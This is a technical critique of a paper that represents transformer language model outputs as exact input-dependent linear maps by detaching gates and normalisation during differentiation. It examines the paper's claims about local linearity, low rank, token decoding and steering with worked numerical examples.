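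$$\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial x_q} = A_{nq}(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial A_{ni}(x)}{\partial x_q}\, x_i.$$

They wanted to know whether the Jacobians of common denoisers are symmetric, because a successful image restoration method had been justified with formulas that hold only if they are. The identity shows that a symmetric filter matrix $A(x)$ does not guarantee a symmetric Jacobian, since the sum on the right can break the symmetry. Other properties of the frozen map, such as its strongest singular directions, may also differ from those of the Jacobian.

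The frozen map $A(x)$ and the Jacobian $J(x)$ can differ even when both reproduce the output. *The Little Engine that Could* (2016), which introduced the restoration method, notes that $f(x) = A(x)x$ looks similar to $f(x) = J(x)x$, which Euler's theorem gives for functions homogeneous of degree 1. One such function, $f(a, b) = ab/(a+b)$, equals 0.5 at $(1, 1)$. If $b/(a+b)$ is treated as a gate on $a$, the frozen map is $(0.5,\ 0)$ and the Jacobian is $(0.25,\ 0.25)$, and both give 0.5. If $b$ then rises to 1.1, the true output is 0.524 and the first-order approximation gives 0.525, but the frozen map still gives 0.5 because $b$ acts only through the gate, which is held fixed.

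### Swish

The gate in Swish is the sigmoid. At $x = 2$ it equals 0.8808, which is the slope of the frozen map. The product rule adds $x$ times the derivative of the sigmoid, which is $2 \times 0.1050 = 0.2100$, for a total derivative of 1.0908.

| | Formula | At 2 | At 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$ | 1.7616 | 1.8709 |
| Frozen map | $0.8808\,x$ | 1.7616 | 1.8497 |
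| Derivative used as a linear map | $1.0908\,x$ | 2.1816 | 2.2906 |
| First-order approximation | $1.7616 + 1.0908\,(x - 2)$ | 1.7616 | 1.8707 |

At 2.1 the frozen map is off by 0.0212 and the first-order approximation by 0.0002. Halving the step to 0.05 halves the frozen map's error and reduces the first-order approximation's error to about a quarter. The frozen map misses about 19% of the change however small the step is, since $0.2100/1.0908 = 0.19$.

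For negative inputs, the frozen map can even get the direction of the change wrong. At $x = -2$ the gate is 0.1192 and Swish gives $-0.2384$. The frozen slope is positive, so the frozen map predicts that raising the input to $-1.9$ raises the output to $-0.2265$. The output actually falls to $-0.2472$, because the gate opens slightly and passes more of the negative input. The true derivative at $x = -2$ is $-0.0908$.

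The discrepancy tends to be larger in SwiGLU, where the output of Swish multiplies a second signal that also depends on the input. Golden freezes the whole Swish factor and lets the second signal vary. In the earlier example, where $xW_1$ is 2, $xW_3$ is 3 and their entry in the product is 5.28, increasing $x$ by 1% increases the true product by 2.3%. The frozen map is linear, so it gives an increase of exactly 1% and misses more than half of the change.

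For Swish, the gap closes far from zero in either direction, where the sigmoid barely changes and the function behaves much like a ReLU. The dropped term is largest near $x = 1.5$, at 0.224, and falls to about 0.0005 at $x = 10$. Its effect in a real model therefore depends on the input values the gates receive and on how the errors of thousands of gates combine over many layers.

### RMSNorm

Normalisation is the more drastic case. Without its small constant and learned factors, RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. For $(3, 4)$ the root mean square is 3.5355, so the frozen map multiplies every vector by $1/3.5355 = 0.2828$. Its matrix is $0.2828\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Applied to $(3, 4)$, it gives $(0.8485,\ 1.1314)$, which is RMSNorm's exact output.

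The Jacobian at the same point is

$$J = 0.2828 \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of the Jacobian times $(3, 4)$ is $0.2828 \times (1.92 - 1.92) = 0$, and the second is $0.2828 \times (-1.44 + 1.44) = 0$. This is correct for small changes, because moving the input along its own direction changes only its length, and RMSNorm cancels changes of length. In the product rule, the frozen part of the response is $(0.8485,\ 1.1314)$, and the change in the normalisation factor cancels it exactly. For a change at right angles to the input, such as a small multiple of $(4, -3)$, the factor doesn't change to first order, so the frozen map and the Jacobian agree.

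So the same layer has a frozen map that gives the whole output and a Jacobian that, applied to the input, gives nothing. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found this problem in gradient times input, a common way of explaining predictions. This method scores each input number by multiplying it by the output's derivative with respect to that number. The method is "conservative" if the scores add up to the output. They proved that in LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean, the total score entering the layer is only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{variance})$ of the total leaving it, where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 remains. Conservation fails in attention because the weights depend on the input, so the product rule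 adds a term that depends on how the attention scores vary together with the vectors being averaged.

To fix this, they treated attention weights and normalisation factors as constants when computing the gradient. In code, calling detach() does this. Golden later applied the same technique to whole language models.

RMSNorm also explains why the ordinary Jacobian cannot reproduce a language model's output. The last step before the output embedding in Llama is an RMSNorm. Ignoring the small constant and the learned factors, the output of that step points in the same direction as its input, while its Jacobian produces only vectors at right angles to that direction. The Jacobian of the whole model is this matrix times the Jacobians of all earlier steps, so any vector it produces is also at right angles to the output it is supposed to match. Consistent with this, Golden found that the ordinary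 Jacobian's reconstruction was "not at all close" for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 14B.

Comparing $J(x)x$ with $f(x)$ tests whether the function is homogeneous of degree 1, and a model that ends in RMSNorm is not, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that the Jacobian is a poor approximation. The full first-order approximation includes a constant term and, by construction, reproduces the output exactly at the prompt. Golden's first version describes the conventional Jacobian as a locally linear approximation that fails to reconstruct the output exactly because the transformer is not linear, but the mismatch comes from leaving out the constant. Only measurements of small changes can show whether the Jacobian predicts them well.

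### Secants, tangents and removing an input

For a function of one number, the frozen slope is the output divided by the input, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the graph. For Swish, this line is a secant, a line through two points of the graph, while the first-order approximation is the tangent. The secant's slope is the average of the derivative between zero and the input. The derivative of Swish rises from 0.5 at zero to 1.0908 at 2, and its average over that interval is 0.8808, the frozen slope at 2.

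In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found the same secant in layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit for an output backwards through a network. They proved that one standard version of the method is equivalent to gradient times input, with the derivative at each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of output to input, $f(z)/z$. This ratio equals the derivative for ReLU, while for Swish it is the sigmoid, which is the frozen gate.

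The ratio is an average derivative only if the function is 0 at 0, as ReLU, Swish and GELU are. The sigmoid on its own is 0.5 at 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the function's slope never exceeds 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, the method failed to produce meaningful scores for networks built from functions that are not 0 at 0. As with biases, the problem is a constant that the input doesn't account for.

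The secant gives the change in output when the input is set to zero, while the tangent approximates the change when the input moves slightly. If the input to Swish goes from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.7616. The secant predicts exactly that, but the tangent predicts a fall of 2.1816. If the input goes from 2 to 2.1, the tangent is more accurate.

Ancona and colleagues make a similar distinction between "global" and "local" attribution, and illustrate it with a linear model, where secant and tangent coincide. Suppose capital in ten years is $1.05$ times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and the amounts invested are \$100,000 and \$1,000. An extra dollar would return almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But most of the final capital, \$105,000 out of \$115,000, comes from the first. So even in a linear model, the effect of changing an input depends on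 the slope, while the input's contribution to the output is the slope times the input. In a nonlinear model, the two calculations may also need different slopes.

Small changes matter for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's output, and for Moon's analysis. In a small example network at the input 0.5, Moon computes how strongly each hidden unit responds to a small change in the input. For the first unit this is 0.740, the derivative of Swish at 0.5, whereas the frozen slope would be 0.622. The derivative is the right number to use because Moon wants to find which units a change in the input can excite and which of them affect the output.

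The case for the secant is weaker with several inputs. The frozen map is a secant for the input as a whole, since setting every input to zero removes the whole output. Removing only one input is different, because it changes the gates for the inputs that remain. For example, $f(a, b) = ab$ has output 6 at $(2, 3)$. If $b$ is the gate, the frozen map is $(3,\ 0)$, which attributes 6 to $a$ and nothing to $b$, even though setting $b$ to zero also removes the whole output. The Jacobian, $(3,\ 2)$, correctly predicts a loss of 6 from removing either input, but the two losses add up to 12, twice the output.

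Ancona and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable for the methods they studied, which include gradient times input and relevance propagation. These methods give each input a single score, which cannot represent interactions between inputs. The scores can therefore predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Ali and colleagues took transformers that classified text, images and molecules, added or removed input features in the order given by various explanation methods, and tracked how the model's behaviour changed. Scores computed with frozen attention weights and normalisation factors did better than existing methods, including ordinary gradient times input, on most tasks. This supports using secants for questions about removal, although the study froze only those two components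 and kept ordinary derivatives elsewhere. This kind of test also mainly checks whether a method ranks the inputs well, which is easier than predicting the size of each effect.

In one of Ancona and colleagues' comparisons, on handwritten digits and a network with smooth tanh units, ordinary gradient times input came closer than the other gradient-based methods to the measured effect of removing single pixels. A plausible reason is that removing one pixel among hundreds barely moves any hidden unit, so the network's gates hardly change, and the tangent tends to predict best when changes are small. Removing one word from a very long prompt might be similar, although a single word can also redirect a lot of attention.

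RMSNorm's output barely changes as the input $(3, 4)$ shrinks, until the input is very close to zero. With a constant of $10^{-5}$ inside the square root, the output still has 99% of its original length when the input has shrunk to less than 1% of its own. The secant slope of 0.2828 is the average derivative along this path, but nearly all of the rise occurs next to the origin, far from any vector the model normally processes. In a language model, the origin also corresponds to no text. Setting a word's embedding to zero leaves an empty position in the prompt, which is not the same as deleting the word. A user who wants to know what happens without "Marin" can run the model on a prompt without it.

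### "Adaptive homogeneous function of order 1"

Golden explains why the method works by calling Swish, and then the whole transformer with its gradient detachments, an "adaptive homogeneous function of order 1". In the first version, Golden calls Swish an "adaptive" linear function and then, more generally, a homogeneous function of order 1. Without the qualifier "adaptive", the second claim is incorrect. Doubling the input of such a function doubles its output, but doubling Swish's input from 2 to 4 raises its output from 1.7616 to 3.9281, not 3.5232. Golden cites Mohan and colleagues here, but they prove homogeneity for bias-free ReLU networks, whose gates depend only on signs. The proof does not apply to Swish because its sigmoid gate also depends on the size of the input.

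With "adaptive" added, the statement is true but much weaker. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.8808 leaves multiplication by 0.8808, which is homogeneous of degree 1 because every linear map is. The same is true of any function of the form $A(x)x$ once $A(x)$ is frozen, including $x^2$, whose output quadruples when the input doubles, and RMSNorm, whose output doesn't change. The phrase therefore describes only the frozen map, and the function itself can scale differently.

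Golden says explicitly that a transformer is not homogeneous of degree 1 and that this is why the detachments are necessary. Readers could still wrongly infer from the shared vocabulary that language models have the properties of bias-free denoisers. In a bias-free denoiser, the map for one image also holds for a brighter copy of it. Doubling every embedding in "The bridge out of Marin is the" would double the output of the frozen map but could not double the output of the model, because the final RMSNorm gives the output the same root mean square, before the learned factors, for practically every input.

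## How a transformer's prediction is rewritten as a linear system

Multiplying out the layers by hand, as one can for a small ReLU network, would be laborious for a language model, so Golden uses a deep-learning library's automatic differentiation instead. The derivative of a linear function is its matrix, so Golden makes the library treat the model as linear while differentiating it, and the resulting derivative is the frozen map. This doesn't change the model's weights or output.

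### Freezing the gates during differentiation

PyTorch, the library that Golden mainly uses, records every operation while a model runs. To differentiate, it works backwards through this record and combines the derivatives of the individual steps by the chain rule. Calling detach() on a value makes PyTorch treat it as a constant during differentiation. For example, $x \cdot x$ at $x = 2$ has an output of 4 and a derivative of 4. If the program detaches the first factor, the output is still 4, but PyTorch computes the derivative as 2, the frozen slope.

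In RMSNorm, Golden detaches the denominator. The code copies the incoming vector, detaches the copy and computes the denominator from it, while the original vector stays in the numerator as a variable. If $x^*$ is the vector that this prompt produces, the layer becomes

$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x^*)}}.$$

In a SwiGLU layer, the whole output of Swish becomes a constant and only the other branch varies:

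$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(x^*W_1) \otimes xW_3\big)\,W_2.$$

In attention, the softmax weights become constants. Queries and keys then have no effect on the derivative, and only the values $V$ vary (here $d$ is the length of a key):

$$\text{Attn}(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^* K^{*\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V(x).$$

Whatever still varies now passes only through fixed matrices, multiplications by constants, and additions. Differentiating the output embedding $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $i$ gives a matrix $J_i^+$, and the output is the sum of each matrix times its embedding:

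$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*.$$

A toy model with two tokens is enough to follow the calculation. Let the embeddings be $x_0 = (1, 7)$ and $x_1 = (2, 2)$, which have root mean squares of 5 and 2. Suppose that the last position attends to the two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and that the value and output matrices change nothing. Attention then outputs $0.75/5 = 0.15$ times $x_0$ plus $0.25/2 = 0.125$ times $x_1$. Adding $x_1$ from the residual stream gives $0.15x_0 + 1.125x_1 = (2.4,\ 3.3)$. Suppose next that the MLP, without its own normalisation, adds 0.375 times the first entry and nothing to the second. The result is $(3.3,\ 3.3)$, and the final RMSNorm divides it by 3.3 to give $(1, 1)$. Collecting the constants for each token gives

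$$J_0^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0625 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0455 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_1^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4688 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3409 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplied by their embeddings, the matrices give $(0.06,\ 0.32)$ and $(0.94,\ 0.68)$, which add up to $(1, 1)$.

Each matrix multiplies only one embedding but depends on the whole prompt. Golden illustrates this by having Llama 3.2 3B generate text from only the marker that opens every text. The model produced "The", a space and "201", the beginning of "The 2019-2020 season". The first prediction has one matrix, the second has two and the third has three. The marker's embedding stays the same, but its matrix changes at each step because each prediction is computed at a later position, with different attention weights and gates.

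The method requires activation functions that can be written as the input times a gate, such as Swish and GELU, and linear layers without biases. A model that meets these conditions needs no further training. Golden contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into more readable features and need new training for each model and layer.

Most parts of the method already existed. Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns in 2021, and Golden describes the method as a direct extension of their framework to models with MLPs and normalisation. The treatment of normalisation follows the code of Mohan and colleagues, who detached the variance in their denoisers. Ali and colleagues, whom Golden does not cite, froze attention weights and normalisation factors together in 2022, but used the result to score inputs. Golden adds the frozen activation gate,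 which completes the linear path through a modern decoder, and also computes the matrices in full and studies them.

### What the numerical checks establish

To test the construction, Golden multiplied each matrix for "The bridge out of Marin is the" by its token's embedding, summed the products, and compared the result with the model's output embedding. The first version of the paper reports errors for 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and the journal version reports them for 64-bit arithmetic. The last column of the table below gives the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can represent.

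| Number format | Relative error | Machine epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | about $10^{-3}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| float32 | about $10^{-6}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| float64 | about $10^{-14}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The error kept shrinking as the precision of the arithmetic increased, which is more convincing than any single error figure because it shows that what remains is rounding error. If the map had left something out, such as a bias vector, extra precision would have reduced the error only to the size of the missing part.

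Golden also improves the measure of error in the journal version. The first version used the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output, which would miss an error of the same size in every entry. The journal version uses the length of the error vector divided by that of the output vector, which would catch it. A second test in the journal version confirmed agreement within absolute and relative tolerances of $10^{-13}$. This tolerance is about 450 times machine epsilon, not about 50 times as the paper states. The figure of 50 fits the measured error of $10^{-14}$.

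The algebra guarantees a match for every prompt, so testing on a single prompt is not a serious weakness. The test mainly checks that the code detaches everything it should and that no bias remains. Because the match is guaranteed, passing is little evidence that the map explains the model. Many other sets of matrices would also pass, since for Llama 3.2 3B and eight tokens the matrices contain about 75 million numbers and the test compares their combined effect with only 3,072.

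The ordinary Jacobian failed the same test, which is unavoidable for a model that ends in RMSNorm. Golden did not measure how well either map predicts the effect of small changes to the input.

Besides the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the journal version covers Phi 4 Mini, Ministral 8B, OLMo 2 7B and a DeepSeek R1 distillation of Qwen 3 8B. The largest model Golden tested in the first version was Llama 3.3 70B, with its weights compressed to four bits. All of these are dense models, in which every token passes through the same weights. Many newer models send each token to a few "expert" MLPs chosen from a larger set. One could freeze that choice like any other gate, but Golden didn't test such a model.

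### From "locally linear" to "pointwise linear"

Golden put "locally linear" in the title of the first version, from May 2025, and treated the close match at the Marin prompt as evidence of local linearity. Local linearity is a claim about nearby inputs, so a match at one input cannot be evidence for it. In the same version, Golden states that the reconstruction fails near the prompt, which contradicts the title if "locally linear" has its usual meaning.

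By the time *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final text in October 2025, Golden had replaced "locally linear" with "equivalent" in the title and "pointwise linear" in the body. Golden says explicitly in that text that the map is not piecewise linear. A nearly identical version for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop uses the same terms. Golden also dropped "nearly exact", which the double-precision results justify.

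The wording matters because a reader who believes that a model is locally linear will use the map to predict how the output changes when the input changes a little. The frozen map can get even the direction of the output's change wrong, as it does for Swish at $-2$.

The final text also drops Golden's claim, made in the first version, that the linear system has no higher-order terms, meaning terms in the square, cube and so on of a change in the input. The frozen map has no such terms because it is linear, but the model does. For example, changing the input of $x^2$ from 2 to $2 + v$ gives $4 + 4v + v^2$. The frozen map, "multiply by 2", gives $4 + 2v$, which lacks the squared term and has half the slope.

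The word "equivalent" is also a problem, because two equivalent systems would normally agree on every input. The abstract limits the claim to a given input sequence, but the title does not. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Golden calls the map an "exact input-dependent linear transform", which is clumsier but harder to misread.

### Cost and longer prompts

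One backward pass through the model gives the derivatives of a single output number with respect to all the embeddings. These derivatives form one row of each token's matrix. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 output numbers, so computing the full set of matrices takes the equivalent of 3,072 backward passes. Golden reports that this takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens in 32-bit precision on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

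The calculation reportedly took 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in 64-bit precision, on a processor with 40 GB of memory. At eight bytes each, the model's 14 billion parameters occupy about 112 GB, so either most of the weights were outside the processor's memory or one of the figures is wrong. Anyone repeating the calculation would be safer planning for more than 40 GB.

Each additional token adds another matrix, so computing them all becomes impractical for longer prompts. Golden instead uses the Lanczos method, which finds the singular vectors with the largest singular values without computing the whole matrix. It only needs the products of the matrix and of its transpose with single vectors, and automatic differentiation can supply both. Multiplying a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose amplifies the directions with the largest singular values most. If the singular values are 10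 and 1, each round multiplies the part along the first direction by 100 and the part along the second by 1, so almost any starting vector soon points along the first. Lanczos also uses the vectors from earlier rounds, which lets it recover several directions at once.

With this method, Golden computed the 16 strongest singular vectors per token for prompts of up to 100 tokens on Gemma 3 4B. On a processor with 80 GB of memory, the longest prompt had just over 400 tokens, with only the strongest vector computed for each token. These prompts are still short compared with ordinary conversations and documents, which can run to many thousands of tokens. The shortcut also loses the method's main attraction, which is reproducing the output exactly, because it sums over only one or 16 directions. Golden acknowledges the loss of precision but doesn't say how large it is.

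### Decoding the matrices into words

Each row of a token's matrix contains the weights that determine how much that token's embedding contributes to one number in the output embedding. Golden takes the rows with the largest norms and finds the token whose embedding is closest in direction to each. For the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the results include "bridge", "Marin" and "is". The columns are vectors in the output embedding space, so the unembedding matrix can decode them as it would a prediction. The decoded columns give plausible continuations such as "most" and "first".

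The singular vectors summarise the same information. The output directions again decode to candidate next tokens, the strongest being "most", the model's actual prediction. The input directions decode to variants of words in the prompt, along with others that Golden describes as not clearly related to it. Input and output directions differ substantially in language models, as one would expect when the input is a prompt and the output is the next token, whereas they nearly coincided in the image denoisers because the input and output there are versions of the same picture.

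One reason to be careful with these lists is that the mathematics does not determine the sign of a singular vector. Reversing both the input and the output direction of a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, but the reversed output direction decodes to different tokens. The sign that matters is the one that gives the input a positive component along the input direction, because the pair then moves the output along the decoded direction. Golden's description of the decoding does not mention the choice of sign.

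The other reason is that much of the agreement is built in. The contributions of all the tokens add up to the output embedding, which the model decodes into its predictions. If one output direction accounts for most of that sum, it must decode to similar tokens. Showing that the singular vectors add information beyond the predictions would require comparing their tokens with the model's most likely next tokens, which takes a single forward pass. Golden does not report this comparison.

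The same problem affects the largest set of examples, which compares Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases such as "To see" and "The fast car". Golden finds that the strongest output direction in both models contains common words that fit the grammar, and suggests that this direction provides a scaffold for more specific meanings. After "To see", both models' lists include "the", "a" and "what". But by Golden's count, only 21 of the 100 phrases fit this description. Common words are also the most likely continuations of a phrase as open as "To see", so any faithful summary of the prediction would include them.

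Weaker directions in Qwen often include Chinese tokens. For "The fast car", several of these tokens mean speed or overtaking. Golden calls this multilingual reasoning and writes that non-English tokens appear in nearly every example, but counts clear cases in 38 examples. A simpler explanation is that Qwen's unembedding matrix may assign similar vectors to "speed" and its Chinese translation, in which case any direction close to one would be close to the other, whatever languages the model uses internally. Golden also reports, based on 14 phrases, that Llama's secondary directions are more abstract than Qwen's. After "Will break", Llama's include "confidentiality" and "promises", while Qwen's include "ties" and "neck". The paper gives no criteria for sorting the phrases and mentions no second rater, so these contrasts are best treated as impressions.

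### Does low rank mean that a few directions do the work?

For the same 100 phrases, Golden measured the stable rank of each token's matrix. For the first token, it averaged about 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. A stable rank of 1.06 means that the squares of all the other singular values add up to 6% of the square of the largest. For later tokens, Qwen's values were higher than Llama's. The first-token figures are not quite comparable, because Llama's input has a begin-of-text marker before the phrase and Qwen's doesn't.

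Golden concludes that the entire forward computation "can be approximated with only a few singular vectors". The singular values alone do not establish this, because each pair of directions contributes $s_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$ to the output, which also depends on how much of the embedding $x$ lies along the input direction $v_i$. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If an embedding of length 1 has a component of 0.05 along $v_1$ and 0.999 along $v_2$, the first direction contributes 0.5 and the second 0.999, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes about twice as much to the output.

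Such a case would be unusual if embeddings pointed in random directions. A random vector of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.018 along any given direction. The matrix multiplies this by 10 along the strong direction, giving 0.18, while all the other directions together give about 0.018 if the stable rank is 1.01. So the inference is reasonable on average. But embeddings are not random, and the model computed its gates from the same embedding that the matrix then multiplies, so the embedding's component along the strong direction could be larger or smaller than this estimate.

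Some input directions decode to words of the prompt, which is some evidence that they line up well with the input, at least for those tokens. This would be easy to check directly, either by sorting the directions by $s_i\,|v_i \cdot x|$ instead of $s_i$, or by keeping only the first few terms of the sum and seeing whether the model still predicts the same word. Golden argues from the singular values and reports neither test.

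Strong contributions from different tokens can also cancel when they are added. Suppose one token contributes $(10,\ 1)$ and another $(-10,\ 1)$. Each contribution lies almost entirely along the first axis, but the total is $(0,\ 2)$, which comes only from their small second components. How much this happens in real models can't be determined from stable ranks and has to be measured separately.

Results for Gemma 3 4B suggest that the strongest direction is not always enough to determine the prediction. The model continues the Marin prompt with "Golden". In layer 31, the last layer listed for this model in Golden's paper, the strongest directions of the first two tokens put "most", "only" and "one" ahead of "Golden". The prediction from these directions alone would be "most". This example is not conclusive, because the model has a few more layers after layer 31.

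In Llama 3.2 3B, Golden found that the stable rank of the cumulative map, from the embeddings to the output of a given layer, falls steadily with depth. The stable rank of the individual layers' maps, however, has a large peak near the end of the network.

The stable rank would decline somewhat with depth even without learning, because multiplying matrices exaggerates differences between singular values. A matrix with singular values of 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.25. Applying it ten times gives singular values of 1,024 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.000001. A transformer's layers are not copies of one matrix, and the residual stream, which carries each vector forward unchanged, weakens the effect. Running the same measurement on a model with random weights would show how much of the decline is due to training. Golden's results include no such control, so it remains unclear how much we can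 learn about language from the low rank.

### Words by layer

Each layer's output also has its own frozen map, so Golden could decode the strongest directions layer by layer. Early layers gave unintelligible tokens, which most of the published lists leave out. In the Qwen model, readable words are common by layer 25, including "bridge", "gateway", "exit" and "highway". The predicted word, "only", becomes prominent some layers later, and by layer 33 it is the top word in the strongest direction for the first token. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the two strongest directions begin at layer 11 to turn towards those of the last layer. "Only" emerges in layer 19, though the model goes on to predict "most". Golden describes the appearance of readable words as "something like a phase change".

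Golden attributes the Qwen lists to Qwen 3 14B in the journal version, but the first version labels them Qwen 3 8B, and the lists are identical for the layers that appear in both versions. Two models of different sizes would not produce identical lists, so one of the labels must be wrong.

The sudden appearance of words may also be due more to the decoding than to the model. The unembedding matrix is trained on the final layer's output, so an early layer could represent bridges in directions that this matrix doesn't map to bridge-related words. Comparing the lists with the logit lens, which decodes each layer's output vector directly, would help to separate what the frozen maps contribute. All of the layer results come from the Marin prompt, so other prompts may not show the same pattern at the same depth.

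The map can attribute content to a token that did not supply it. In the lists for Llama 3.1 8B, which Golden gives in the first version, the first token is the begin-of-text marker, and by layer 20 its strongest direction decodes to "bridge", "toll", "San" and "SF". The marker is the same in every prompt, and in a decoder each position can only use earlier ones, so the marker's position never receives any information about bridges. That information must have entered through later positions, where it set the attention weights and gates. Once those are frozen, they become part of the matrix, and the map attributes content from the rest of the prompt to the marker. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to trace the output back to the words that caused it.

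Golden also finds that the first token has the largest singular values in every model, and attributes this to the mixing of position and meaning in the map. Another likely contributor is the attention sink, in which many decoders give the first token a large share of attention regardless of what it is.

### The steering pilot

The last experiment uses the frozen map of one phrase to change the model's response to another. Steering normally means adding a fixed vector to the output of a middle layer so that the model's text drifts towards some topic. Golden instead computes the detached Jacobian of a middle layer $L$ for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". This matrix then multiplies the embeddings of a new prompt, and the result is mixed with the layer's normal output $f_L$ in a proportion set by $\lambda$:

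$$f_L(x) = \lambda\, f_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1 - \lambda)\, J_L^+(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}.$$

The remaining layers run as usual. With this change, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Given the start of a sentence about a trip to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned a Grand Canyon trail named after the bridge. Gemma 3 12B's text about New York included a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". These three continuations are all the evidence in the paper, and its table labels them pilot results.

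Golden takes the success of steering as validation that the detached Jacobian "captures actual semantic representations". Three examples are too few to support that claim, and the low rank of the matrices suggests a simpler explanation. If a matrix has one dominant direction, its output is close to a multiple of $u_1$ for nearly every input. Multiplying a new prompt's embeddings by that matrix then has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector that represents "Golden Gate Bridge", which is ordinary steering. The matrices of a middle layer have a higher stable rank than those of the whole model, so their effect may be less similar to ordinary steering.

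The obvious comparison would be to add the middle layer's normal output for "The Golden Gate" to the new prompt, which requires no Jacobian. If that worked equally well, the experiment would show only that the layer's output contains the idea of the bridge. The formula also does not specify how the matrices of a three-word phrase pair up with the six words of "Here is a painting of the". Steering applies the map to a different prompt from the one it came from, where it no longer reproduces the model's output, so success would be evidence that the matrix is useful for steering, not that the reconstruction is exact.

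## Why many linear maps fit the same output

When the input and output are single numbers, such as 2 and 4, only one multiplier turns the input into the output, in this case 2. But if the input is a list of two or more numbers, many matrices produce the same output from it, and Golden's detached Jacobian is only one of them. Reproducing the output exactly therefore does not show that the detached Jacobian describes how the model works.

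### A matrix that always works

For any nonzero input vector $x$ and any output vector $y$, an exact linear map is

$$M = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Here $y\,x^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $y_i x_j$. Multiplying $M$ by $x$ gives $y$, because $x^\top x$ equals $\|x\|^2$ and cancels the denominator. For example, if the input is $(2, 3)$ and the output is 5.2848, the map is $(0.8130,\ 1.2196)$.

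If a matrix $M$ sends $x$ to $y$, so do infinitely many others, because $M + B$ also sends $x$ to $y$ whenever $B$ sends $x$ to zero. For the input $(2, 3)$, each row of $B$ can be any multiple of $(3, -2)$, since $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 3 = 0$.

An exact map exists whether $y$ is the output of a transformer, a list of dice rolls, or the output of another model for another prompt. The process that produced $y$ need not resemble a matrix multiplication, so the existence of an exact map is not evidence about the mechanism. Exact maps exist even for networks with biases, where Golden's method leaves a constant term. For example, $3x + 1$ equals 7 at $x = 2$, and so does $3.5x$.

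Low rank isn't sufficient evidence either, because a map can have low rank without containing any information about the network's layers. The matrix $M$, for example, has rank 1, so it has a single pair of singular directions and a stable rank of exactly 1. The low stable ranks that Golden measured are still a property of the detached Jacobian, since most exact maps are not close to rank 1.

The same formula works for a whole prompt if each token $i$ has the matrix $y\,x_i^\top / \sum_j \|x_j\|^2$. The output direction of every such matrix is the model's output embedding, which decodes to "most" for the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B. The input direction is the token's embedding, so for "bridge" it decodes to "bridge". These maps would score well on a test of whether their strongest directions decode to sensible words, although they contain only the prompt and the answer. However, each matrix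 has only one direction, so this formula can't account for the weaker directions that Golden decodes to words such as "coast" and "highway".

### The choice inside a SwiGLU layer

Golden doesn't construct the map from the output in this way. The detached Jacobian follows the model's own operations, which rules out most of the alternatives, but some of these operations can be frozen in more than one way. A function with two inputs is enough to see this:

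$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{Swish}(x_1) \times x_2.$$

For the pair of entries $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 3)$, a SwiGLU layer outputs $1.7616 \times 3 = 5.2848$. In the equations for SwiGLU, Golden freezes the Swish branch, which leaves the linear map $1.7616\,x_2$. One could equally well freeze $x_2$ at 3 and the sigmoid inside Swish at 0.8808, which leaves $2.6424\,x_1$. Both maps reproduce the output at $(2, 3)$ exactly.

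| Map at $(2, 3)$ | Coefficients | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish branch frozen | $(0,\ 1.7616)$ | 0 | 5.2848 | 5.2848 |
| $x_2$ and sigmoid frozen | $(2.6424,\ 0)$ | 5.2848 | 0 | 5.2848 |
| Average of these two maps | $(1.3212,\ 0.8808)$ | 2.6424 | 2.6424 | 5.2848 |
| $y\,x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ | $(0.8130,\ 1.2196)$ | 1.6261 | 3.6587 | 5.2848 |
| Gradient | $(3.2724,\ 1.7616)$ | 6.5447 | 5.2848 | 11.8295 |

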